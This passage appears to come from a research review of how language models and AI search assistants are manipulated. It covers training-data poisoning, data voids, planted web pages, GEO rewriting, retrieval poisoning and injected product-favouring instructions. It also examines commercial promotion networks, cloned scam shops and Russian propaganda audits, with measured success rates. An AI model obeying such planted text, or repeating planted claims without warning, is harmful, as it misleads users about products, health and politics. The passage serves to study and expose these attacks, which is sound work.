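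Spinning can also take effect sooner than poisoning. A single spinning run on BART took 22 hours on one graphics card, and the attacker could release the model the next day. A planted comment has no effect until a crawler collects it and a developer trains and releases a new model, which could take many months. By then, real customers may have written reviews of Ulvexa that would dilute the poison. But text in a public archive can reach several developers and several generations of models without further work, while a spun model affects only the people who use it or train on its outputs.

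Poisoning also leaves more evidence in the data. Someone who spins a model can keep the altered articles private, and a victim who downloads the finished model never sees them, whereas comments planted to poison a model have to be public to work. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of pieces of propaganda, and researchers at DFRLab, which investigates disinformation, consider it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models. DFRLab's audit *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's pages in Common Crawl. This shows that outsiders can look for such pages, though it doesn't prove that the pages changed any model's answers.

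A new name makes this search much easier. Someone who suspected that Coca-Cola had poisoned a dataset would have to find the planted text among a vast number of genuine mentions. If most pages that mention Ulvexa carry similar praise in their comments, a search for the name would reveal the campaign almost immediately. The seller could try to hide the name as Wallace and colleagues did, but the effect would be weaker and the attack much harder. For closed models, only the developer can search the full training data, and it would first need a reason to look for Ulvexa.

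## Experiments with pages planted for search assistants

A web page planted for a search assistant can work much sooner than text planted for training, because the assistant reads the page while it answers. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) posted articles about an invented concept, and the chatbot Doubao cited their work the next day. To use this method, the seller of Ulvexa has to make sure the assistant finds the page and picks it over others.

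### From the question to the answer

A search assistant usually writes its own search queries instead of using the user's exact words. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 80 questions to ChatGPT 20 times each and read the technical record of every search. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT wrote an average of 1.45 queries per answer, none of which matched the user's question exactly. The searches for each answer returned an average of about 23 main pages, and the answer cited 6.5, counting supporting pages grouped under a citation. The same question often led to different pages, and 44.5% of all candidate pages turned up in only one of the 20 runs.

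A publisher can't edit an assistant's search queries but can influence whether the assistant finds and uses its page. The page has to be in the index that the assistant searches and resemble the queries closely enough to rank near the top. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about American home internet to a small OpenAI model with web search. The model cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th, and it never cited a page that its search had not returned. The publisher also controls what the page says, which may affect whether the model uses it and what it repeats.

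The user has to supply the name, because if a parent asks which supplements are safe for children, the assistant is unlikely to search for Ulvexa. In Chen and Koudas's tests, the model included a brand in its search queries 67% of the time when it already associated that brand with the question, and 11% of the time otherwise. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a seller could claim in a parents' forum that only Ulvexa had helped their child, and urge others to look it up. Their experiment starts after this step, so it doesn't show how many parents would ask an assistant about it.

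Once somebody asks about an obscure name, the retrieved pages matter a great deal. Chen and Koudas ran a second set of questions, about business software from small vendors that the model hardly knew. The odds that an answer named a vendor were about 40 times as high when the answer cited an outside page naming that vendor. For the big internet providers, they were only about four times as high, presumably because the model often named those companies from memory.

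### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for a search query that turns up few or no results. Most data voids are harmless until something makes a lot of people search for the same words. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019) describes five kinds that manipulators exploit.

When news breaks, people start searching before reporters have published much. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups were online before any official information. Manipulators can also coin a new term, fill the search results for it with their own pages and then get other people to use it. Ulvexa is a term of this kind. Outdated terms create a gap in search results more slowly, because writers stop using a term long before people stop searching for it.

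The other two kinds depend on how people phrase a question. Golebiewski and boyd use "fragmented concepts" for cases where two phrases for the same thing lead to different pages, as happened in 2018 with searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles". They use "problematic queries" for loaded or disturbing searches, such as whether the Holocaust happened, which return bad pages unless someone publishes good ones that address the same wording.

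### A planted page for each of 56 claims

Guerra and colleagues tested all five kinds on real assistants. They invented 56 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and had ChatGPT write a web page of 700 to 1,000 words for each, in the style of a real publication. The pages contained made-up names and figures that the researchers could recognise in an answer. To avoid doing harm, they chose mostly silly claims, such as that small aircraft are always red. They did not test Ulvexa, which was only an illustration.

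The researchers published one page for each of 56 claims. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. The planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers (56 × 3 × 3), or 31%. The percentages in the table come from adding up the results for individual pages.

| Kind of data void | Example from the experiment | Answers in which the page appeared | Odds ratio |
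|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | An invented reason why small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are red | 49% | 3.57 |
| New term | "Microbiome Boost Therapy", a rapid treatment for the gut | 33% | 1.19 |
| Outdated term | "Heart balm actions", an old type of lawsuit with a new invented meaning | 29% | 1.10 |
| Fragmented concept | "Dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication | 27% | 0.74 |
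| Problematic query | Governments use 5G towers to move people to rural areas | 19% | 0.29 |

The odds of an event are its probability p divided by 1 − p. To separate the influences on success, Guerra and colleagues fitted the model

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + kind + site + writing + assistant + tone + subject + u

where p is the probability that the page appears, each word stands for the effect of that factor, and u is an adjustment for each claim, since answers about the same claim tend to be alike. The odds ratio of 3.57 means that breaking news multiplied the odds by 3.57 compared with the average of the five kinds, if nothing else changed. For example, a page with a 20% chance of appearing would have a 47% chance instead. Only breaking news and problematic queries differed significantly from the average. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages and that loaded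 questions make models more cautious, but they did not test either explanation.

Results for individual claims varied much more than these averages. The page about Microbiome Boost Therapy, perhaps the closest thing to Ulvexa, appeared in five of nine answers. A page about an invented hair tool that supposedly cures headaches appeared in eight, and one about an invented spice in none. Differences between claims accounted for about 37% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The seller therefore couldn't assume that Ulvexa would do as well as the average new term.

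### The site mattered more than the writing

Guerra and colleagues put the pages on sites with three levels of visibility. The high-visibility site was more than six years old, and other sites already linked to it. The medium- and low-visibility sites were new and hosted on GitHub Pages, but the researchers manually submitted only the medium-visibility ones to Google.

| Visibility | Pages | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All answers | Odds ratio |
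|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% | 17.5 |
| Medium | 21 | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% | 3.43 |
| Low | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.02 |

Without the low-visibility pages, the overall success rate rises from 31% to 42.3%. The odds ratios are less precise than they look. The low-visibility pages never appeared, so the data can't show exactly how much worse their chances were, and their odds ratio of 0.02 depends partly on the statistical model's assumptions. The other two ratios do too, because the average they are compared with includes the low group. Comparing high with medium directly avoids most of this problem, and shows that high-visibility pages had about five times the odds of medium-visibility ones (17.5 ÷ 3.43).

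The low-visibility pages may have failed because no search engine had found them after 25 days. If so, an attacker could solve most of the problem by submitting the page to Google, which takes little effort. Guerra and colleagues stress that visible sites are costly, and an old domain with links from other sites does take more work to get. But the old site's advantage came mainly from Gemini and Sonar Pro. ChatGPT showed the medium-visibility pages slightly more often than the old site's pages, although the two groups covered different claims.

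Page style had no detectable effect. Before the experiment, Guerra and colleagues had looked for features of the pages ChatGPT retrieved when it searched for answers to difficult research questions. Pages with correct technical terms had more than twice the odds of being retrieved, as did pages with statistics, while fluent prose lowered the odds by a third. They then gave 46 of the 56 planted pages five promising features: technical terms, statistics, links to sources, an early summary and a safety note. These pages did no better than the ten without them. Relative to the average of the two groups, the odds ratio was 0.91 for pages with the features and 1.10 for pages without.

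Guerra and colleagues conclude that the features did not change the odds by a factor of two or more in either direction. That may be too confident, since only ten pages lacked the features and success varied widely between claims. Still, the result makes sense in a data void, where a well-written page may have no other relevant page to compete with.

### What counts as success

A page "succeeded" if an answer cited it, used its content without citing it, or only listed it as a source. Of the 156 successes, 144 were citations, five used the content without a link, and seven listed the link without using the content. An answer that cited the page but called it unreliable still counted as a success.

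A warning probably spoils much of the effect for the seller, so Guerra and colleagues looked for warnings in the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page. Only 40 contained a caveat, such as that no official source had confirmed the claim. The other 109 had no warning, which is about 22% of all 504 answers, or 30% if the low-visibility pages are left out. Breaking-news claims got into answers most often, but they also came with warnings more often than average.

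Even an answer without a warning could be fairly harmless. The page on "dual proof login shielding" described ordinary two-factor authentication under an odd name, so an assistant that used it might have explained the idea correctly. When only one page on the web defines a new term, reporting that definition is not obviously a mistake. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone would believe the answers. A parent's decision depends on whether the assistant says that Ulvexa is safe, and a link to the seller's page doesn't show whether it said so.

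The user's tone made no significant difference to how often the planted page appeared, which was in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% to neutral ones and 28% to skeptical ones. But among answers that used or cited the page, 41% of those to skeptical questions included a warning, compared with 16% of those to neutral questions. When the two results are combined, 15% of skeptical questions and 25% of neutral ones led to an answer with a planted page and no warning. Skepticism may therefore help more than the appearance rates alone suggest, although Guerra and colleagues did not test this combined outcome.

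The researchers also added phrases from the planted page to the neutral questions, as if the seller had taught people what to ask. The page then appeared in 38% to 39% of answers, compared with 29% to 32% without them. For Ulvexa, this would mean that a forum post could both spread the name and give parents other words to search for.

### Two gaps in the evidence

Guerra and colleagues did not plant false pages about well-covered topics for comparison, so the 31% shows that an attacker can exploit a data void, but not that a void is easier to exploit than a well-covered topic. One claim came close to such a test because it concerned the heavily reported Epstein case, and its page got into only one of nine answers. A fair comparison would need to vary the amount of online coverage while keeping the topic the same, which is hard to arrange. It would also mean planting false information where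 many people might see it.

The models tested are another limitation, since all three companies now have newer ones. ChatGPT's way of searching had already changed by GPT-5.5. According to Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Instant wrote 2.36 queries per answer and looked at 39 main pages, compared with 1.45 and 23 for GPT-5.5 Instant, although they tested the older model on fewer questions. Looking at fewer pages might make a planted page less likely to turn up, or it might leave fewer other pages to contradict it. Nobody has rerun the 56 claims on the newer models.

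### Posts on sites that assistants already cite

The experiment by Liu and colleagues partly fills the first gap. They tested ten assistants, six of them Chinese, and planted articles on sites the assistants already cited often, such as Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. One set of articles described an invented concept, another promoted an invented product, and a third took a side in a technology debate that was already widely covered. The last two columns include only answers from the day an assistant first cited one of the articles.

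| Topic | Assistants that cited an article, out of ten | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated a distinctive detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Existing debate | 3 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The difference between the invented concept and the existing debate fits the idea that data voids are easier to exploit. But novelty can't be the whole explanation, because the web had no information about the invented product either, and it did only somewhat better than the debate. The product questions were requests for comparisons and buying advice, which plenty of other pages offer, whereas the concept questions began with what the thing was. Ulvexa might therefore do well when a parent asks what it is but badly when the parent asks which supplement to buy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the topics differed in too many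 ways to isolate one cause.

The results for the product also show that assistants can cite a page without repeating its distinctive details. They cited the articles in more than a third of the counted answers but repeated such details in fewer than one in twenty. The two rates were much closer in a follow-up with ten more invented topics, including foods, places and other products. Liu and colleagues published three posts on each topic and collected 2,100 answers, of which 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a distinctive detail. The citation rate is close to the 31% in the other experiment, but the two experiments used different numbers of pages, different sites and mostly different assistants, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

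The choice of site again mattered a lot. For five obscure travel topics, Liu and colleagues put one article on a site that the assistants often cited and a matching article on a site that they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. On the most successful of the other sites, it took 20 posts before one appeared. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week, though a week is a short time for a new site.

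An attacker doesn't need to own a well-known site to benefit from one. Of the 20 sites that each assistant cited most, an average of about 13 let ordinary users publish. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 such platforms, and 15 of them put up no serious obstacle to either. This weakens the argument that visibility is expensive, because the seller of Ulvexa can borrow another site's standing for free. (Companies already sell this as a service.)

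More articles brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. A topic with one article on Sohu got 24 citations across the ten assistants, and a topic with 20 articles got 128. Each article count was tested on a different invented topic, so differences between the topics may explain some of the increase. Removing a page doesn't immediately undo its effect. Liu and colleagues deleted their first set of articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing them four days later.

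### Laboratory tests of wording

Website owners have long tried to rank higher in search engines. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the equivalent for search assistants: writing and placing web content so that assistants cite or repeat it. Most researchers have studied the writing rather than the placement, because they can do so without changing the live web. They give a model a fixed set of pages, rewrite one of them and check whether the model ranks or cites it differently.

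For *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) collected 13,746 shopping requests from Reddit and matched each with ten Amazon listings. In a test with 2,000 of the requests, they had a language model rewrite one listing so that other models would rank it higher. Rewrites by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the product up by a little over half a place on average, while those by the weaker GPT-4o mini moved it down by about a third of a place. They also had GPT-4.1 try fifteen popular writing styles, such as an authoritative tone or an added list of questions and answers. Most of these failed to help, and the best gained 0.14 places. A program that repeatedly revised the rewriting instructions did significantly better than any of the styles.

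The rewrites that Monaco and colleagues tested, described at the start, moved pages even less. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, got better results by working out why a model had not cited a particular page, then changing only about 5% of the text. This raised citation rates by a relative 15% to 40%. They also found that standard rewriting can harm pages on obscure subjects, so the seller of Ulvexa has a reason not to rely on generic advice.

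### Injected documents and hidden instructions

Other laboratory attacks add false documents to the collection that a model searches, a method called retrieval poisoning. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, describe the text of these documents as having two parts. One part resembles the questions that users are likely to ask, so that the search finds the document. The other changes how the model describes or ranks the target after reading it. For a company chatbot that searches internal files, the attacker needs permission to add a file or a way around the access controls. On the public web, anyone can add a page, but it has to compete with all the others.

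The *ClashEval* tests described earlier showed that the second part often works once the model has the document. But the researchers gave the model the document directly, so they did not test the first part.

An attacker can also add text to a page that tells the model to favour a product. Wen and colleagues compare several studies in which similar text promoted a product. Kumar and Lakkaraju computed the text using an open model's weights, Pfrommer and colleagues used software to search for it, and Nestaas and colleagues wrote it by hand. Nestaas and colleagues tested theirs on live assistants but limited the searches to websites they had set up themselves.

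Unlike an ordinary false page, such text looks suspicious to anyone who reads it, including another model. Bagga and colleagues tried 14 manipulations of product listings. When they asked the ranking model to name any listings that looked misleading, obvious manipulation tended to backfire. The pages planted by Guerra and colleagues contained no instructions, so such a check would have had less to find.

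### Why gains from wording may not carry over

In nearly all of these laboratory studies, the model has already received the attacker's text. On the live web, the page also has to get that far:

P(the page affects the answer) = P(the assistant retrieves it) × P(it affects the answer, once retrieved)

In the laboratory studies, the assistant always retrieves the page, and researchers try to raise the probability that it then cites the page. Suppose an assistant retrieves a page for 2% of relevant questions and cites it in 10% of those cases, or 0.2% of all relevant questions. Better wording that raises the 10% to 14%, the largest gain that Tian and colleagues report, would raise the total to only 0.28%. Getting the unchanged page retrieved for 20% of the questions would raise it to 2%.

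Chen and Koudas found that, in practice, ChatGPT's citations depend much more on retrieval than on a page's features. They counted how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website over 90 days. How often its searches returned a page, and how high they ranked it, explained 32% of the variation in these counts, while the page's features explained 2.8%. A good position on Google wouldn't guarantee retrieval, since 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were not among Google's top 50 results for the same queries.

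Their data also suggest why so much advice about wording seems to work. Pages with a block of questions and answers got 18% more citations across all websites, but 3% fewer than other pages on the same website, a difference small enough to be chance. The most-cited websites use such blocks more often. Guerra and colleagues may have run into the same problem when they chose their five features, because they compared pages from different websites.

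The order of the pages can distort a laboratory result too. When Chen and Koudas gave a ChatGPT model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. A test that always puts the rewritten page in the same place doesn't show whether the wording would work elsewhere in the list. Live results also keep changing. When they asked the same question twice on the same day, the cited pages overlapped by only 15%.

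Wording can still help with retrieval if it brings the page closer to what people ask. Among pages on the same website, those with a paragraph that more closely matched one of the questions had about 15% more citations per standard deviation of closeness. This would be easy for Ulvexa, because a page titled "Is Ulvexa safe for children?" would be the only one to match the parent's question almost word for word.

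## Manipulated answers observed in public use

Companies already sell page placements like those researchers have tested, and some of the manipulated answers reach ordinary users. Most known cases involve search assistants, possibly in part because the links in their answers make planted pages easier to detect than a slant in a model's weights.

### An invented wristband on Chinese television

On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV used its annual consumer-rights programme to show how a seller can get chatbots to recommend a product that doesn't exist. According to China Media Project (2026), someone from the industry bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a Chinese shopping site and used it to promote an invented smart wristband, the Apollo-9. The publicity included reviews by fictional customers and praise from fictional experts. There were more than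 ten fake articles in total, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reported that one chatbot credited the wristband with "quantum-entanglement sensors".

City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* reports that two models listed the Apollo-9 when the tester asked for smart health bracelets without naming a brand. This is encouraging for the seller of Ulvexa, who also wants to reach people who don't know the name. The models may have listed the Apollo-9 because the articles about it matched the general question. But CCTV showed only one success, so viewers can't tell whether other attempts failed.

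A blog post by aritang says that a video maker repeated the trick the next day with another invented product. It also says that chatbots now identify the Apollo-9 as the fake from the programme, because news coverage has replaced the fake articles as the main source about it. If so, the publicity filled one data void but did not make the models better at recognising other fakes.

### From two paid articles to 1,985 accounts

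In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a GEO company for two articles about a fictitious company. An account on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, and one on the news platform 360kuai published them. These were the only articles in the study that the researchers knew for certain to be paid promotion.

They found more accounts by searching for the names of the service's clients, since a promotional article has to name what it promotes. Their program collected other articles from the accounts they had already found, and a language model picked out likely clients from the titles. The program dropped general terms and famous brands, because ordinary people write about those too. It then searched Bilibili, 360kuai and Baidu's publishing platform, Baijiahao, for the remaining names.

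An account counted as part of the network if it had published something since the start of 2025 and met at least one of these conditions:

- it had written about at least two clients
- it shared an identical or similar title about a client with another account
- it had posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts

The program searched the new accounts' articles for further clients and repeated the process until few new accounts turned up. It found 11,680 accounts and accepted 3,755. Tang and colleagues collected the articles of 2,016 of these and set aside 31 genuine news outlets. The remaining 1,985 accounts had published roughly 733,000 articles, of which they classified 466,357 as paid promotion.

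The researchers inferred that classification. Only 11% of the 466,357 articles named an identified client in the title. For about half, the researchers relied on typical wording in the title, and for another third, on a text classifier. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect.

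The test for accounts has a weakness too. A person read the complete article lists of 72 accounts and judged that 65 belonged to the network. The program had accepted 60 of those 65 and five of the other seven. Seven accounts are too few to measure how often it wrongly accepts an account. Such mistakes are plausible, because a blogger who reviews products could easily have written about two clients. The program also missed accounts, and Tang and colleagues estimate that it found about 66% of the Bilibili accounts that its method could have reached. The network could therefore be larger or smaller than the count suggests. It could also be several businesses, because a client that hires two agencies would link their accounts.

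The evidence that many of the accounts work together is stronger. For 98 of 175 lesser-known clients on Bilibili, accounts posted about the client in the same weeks more often than chance would explain. Across platforms, 363 pairs of accounts shared at least five titles, and the copy typically appeared 32 minutes after the original. The accounts have few followers, with a median of nine on Bilibili, so the articles depend on search engines and assistants to find them.

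Almost all of the promotion for lesser-known clients was for ordinary goods and services, including 17% for health products. One title template, a question about which brand of liver-support tablets is best and safest, appeared 448 times across 176 accounts. The seller of Ulvexa would want a similar article about children's supplements. Such articles usually rank several brands and put the client first. Among the main group of Bilibili accounts, these articles grew from 16% of promotions in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

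### How many cited pages came from the network

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants ten questions, usually three times each, and collected 254 answers. Nine of the questions asked for recommendations in a client's line of business, such as which brand of liver pills is good. In their answers to these nine, the assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. The researchers traced the pages to the network using three levels of strictness.

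| Level | A page counts if | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | An account in the network published it | 4.5% |
| Extended | It meets the strict test, its title closely matches a network article about the same client, or its byline names a network account | 7.2% |
| Broad | It meets the extended test, or it mentions the client anywhere | 20% |

The strict level misses copies on websites that the researchers didn't search. The broad level includes those copies but also independent reviews and news, so its 20% figure is not the share of pages that were planted. Even a page counted at the strict level is not necessarily paid promotion. Removing real news outlets and mistaken matches lowered the first two figures to 3.9% and 5.8%.

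Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, cited about 60 of the roughly 70 pages that met the strict test. Baidu also runs Baijiahao, where many of the network's accounts publish. ChatGPT cited no pages at the strict or extended level and 16% at the broad level. But the researchers tested versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, through a developer interface, so people using ChatGPT in October 2026 may have seen different results.

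A second test measured how often assistants mentioned 14 clients with long-running campaigns. The researchers compared each client with a leading brand they chose from outside the network. Each of eight assistants answered one question per client three times, which gave 334 usable answers. The assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in 68%. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so the test amounts to 14 comparisons rather than 334, too few for the 16-point gap to be statistically significant.

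### Why the figures show association, not cause

The 52% rate for these lesser-known brands doesn't show that the articles caused the mentions, because nobody measured how often the assistants named the brands before the campaigns began. Some of the clients also have independent coverage, and a company that can pay for months of articles may advertise in other ways too.

In the first test, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it and in 15% of the others. The pages may have influenced the answers, but the brand's popularity could also explain the difference, because more pages mention a popular brand and assistants recommend it more often, whether or not anyone has paid.

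Among the 14 clients, Tang and colleagues found no significant relationship between how many articles a client had and how often assistants named it, and a separate test of 40 others showed almost exactly zero correlation. This might suggest that the articles didn't cause the mentions, but it is possible that a few articles in the right place are enough and the rest add nothing, which would hide an effect. The subject of the question mattered far more, though the researchers don't know why. In five categories, including exam preparation, assistants named the client at least 79% of the time, while in four others, including cat food, they did so at most 17% of the time.

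The best evidence of influence is the phrase "one king and four queens", which the network's articles use for a hierarchy of bicycle makers with a client as king. Since June 2024, 188 accounts have published 1,185 articles naming this client. When the researchers asked for a ranking of road-bike brands, Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Gemini also repeated it, citing one of the network's Bilibili articles. Popularity alone would not explain such distinctive wording. However, an article on PCauto, a site outside the known network, shares a 2,630-character passage with one of the network's articles, and Tang and colleagues can't tell who copied whom. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

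The network could not hide bad news about one client, a stock-advice company. When the researchers asked whether the company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned a penalty from its regulator, although some cited articles in which the network defended the company. But when they asked which GEO companies were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network advertises.

The experiments with planted pages give better evidence of cause, because the researchers made up the claims, so an assistant could hardly have got them from anywhere else. To test a commercial service in the same way, researchers could invent several similar brands, pay to promote a random half of them and compare the answers.

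### The Chinese enforcement campaign

The day after the CCTV programme, China's market regulator promised to investigate the abuses the programme had exposed (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches*). Chinese law already required advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements, and a 2024 enforcement guide applied this rule to unlabelled online promotion. Under that standard, an unlabelled article that promotes a client is covert advertising even if everything in it is true.

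According to Tang and colleagues, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced on 30 April a campaign against the misuse of AI. Its second bulletin, on 2 September, listed malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning. Security researchers usually use the term more narrowly.

The number of accounts in the network that posted promotions each month did not fall after the programme, but the style of the promotions changed. The programme had used ranked lists as its main example. On Bilibili, the share of promotions with titles offering a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%.

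The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until the end of August. In the first days of September, 71 of its 80 articles were not rankings. Most of these called rankings or AI answers misleading, then presented the client's "real" standing. The timing fits the bulletin of 2 September, but Tang and colleagues can't link the two, and the clients may have ordered something different.

### A false champion and fake shops

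A BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. He had made up the claim to show how easy such manipulation was. The subject was probably a data void, which would have made it easier.

Scammers have more harmful aims. Ask Silver, a service that checks for scams, found that ChatGPT had linked to cloned versions of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) explains that Russell & Bromley became insolvent in January 2026 and no longer has its own website, although people still search for its shoes and bags. The closure effectively created a data void around a famous name. Dunelm still has an official website, so the scam can work even when the real site exists. A representative of Ask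 Silver suggested that someone might have poisoned the model behind ChatGPT, but a search that returned the cloned pages would explain the links just as well.

In November 2026, the company Podqi published a larger audit of shopping answers. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether they shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Landymore reports that Perplexity showed risky websites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The risky sites impersonated a real shop, posed as one that had closed or sold imitations. Results were worst for smaller brands. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

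Podqi is a commercial vendor, so it may benefit from alarming results. It also chose the questions, and those about regional websites produced more risky answers than others. The audit doesn't show that anyone designed the sites to fool chatbots, since a fake shop made for ordinary search engines could appear in their answers in the same way.

While mapping the network, Tang and colleagues also found 335 accounts whose article titles mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. They left these out because the accounts seemed to belong to a different operation, so the study doesn't show whether any assistant passed on the hotline numbers.

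### Russian propaganda: flooding or data voids

Researchers disagree about why chatbots sometimes repeat claims from the Pravda network, the pro-Kremlin websites that DFRLab found in Common Crawl. One explanation is that the network deliberately publishes so much that its claims get into training data and search results, a tactic called LLM grooming. The other is that chatbots cite these sites when they find little else on a subject.

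NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argued in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network was flooding the web with articles to influence AI tools. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month, which suggests that people are not the intended audience. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

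NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It used three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt intended to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, that some were designed to get around safety filters, and that it had not separated repeating a claim from flagging it as disinformation. NewsGuard did count an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution.

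Alyukov and colleagues put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, including four that did both. How often answers linked to a Pravda site depended heavily on the type of question.

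| Type of question | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Three on well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Five on details found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues favour data voids as the explanation because the links appeared only for obscure claims. They argue that successful flooding would have produced links for all kinds of questions.

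This argument is weaker than it looks, because the pattern in the table fits both explanations. If flooding works at all, it should work best on obscure claims, which few other pages contradict. The results also varied greatly by chatbot. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, Grok gave six, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. Yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. It could have taken these claims from other pages or its training data, or it could have guessed. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would help separate these possibilities, but neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues did so.

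Riddle Russia points out that the two explanations are also compatible. A propaganda campaign can produce a bad page, which an assistant then cites because of a data void. Propagandists can also create the void themselves by making up a story with unusual details. Lawfare describes several chatbots repeating false corruption stories as fact. The stories named luxury properties, including the Vuni Palace hotel and casino in Cyprus.

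Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They seem right about its methods, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them.

### Later audits of propaganda in chatbot answers

Later audits produced very different figures, largely because they used different questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine. Five models' answers agreed with the propaganda less than 10% of the time when the question was about a propaganda claim, and even less often when it came from ordinary news.

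The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models on questions chosen because mainstream outlets had barely covered them. One asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. In many of these answers, the models attributed the claim to its source or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

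NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran, but left out the prompts intended to produce misinformation. The chatbots fully debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Demos, a British think tank, tested claims by one Russian propaganda group, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one answer in six supported or amplified them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

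| Audit | Source of the questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims from the Pravda network, including prompts meant to produce misinformation | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | A mix of well-known and obscure claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | Claims by one propaganda group | About 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
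| NPR | Recent false claims from three countries | 180 | About 25% failed to debunk the claim fully |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, often with its source or a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro | Automatic selection from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda |

The audit that searched for data voids found the highest rate, which fits the view that thin coverage makes assistants vulnerable. But the comparison is rough because the audits also tested different models and used different definitions of failure.

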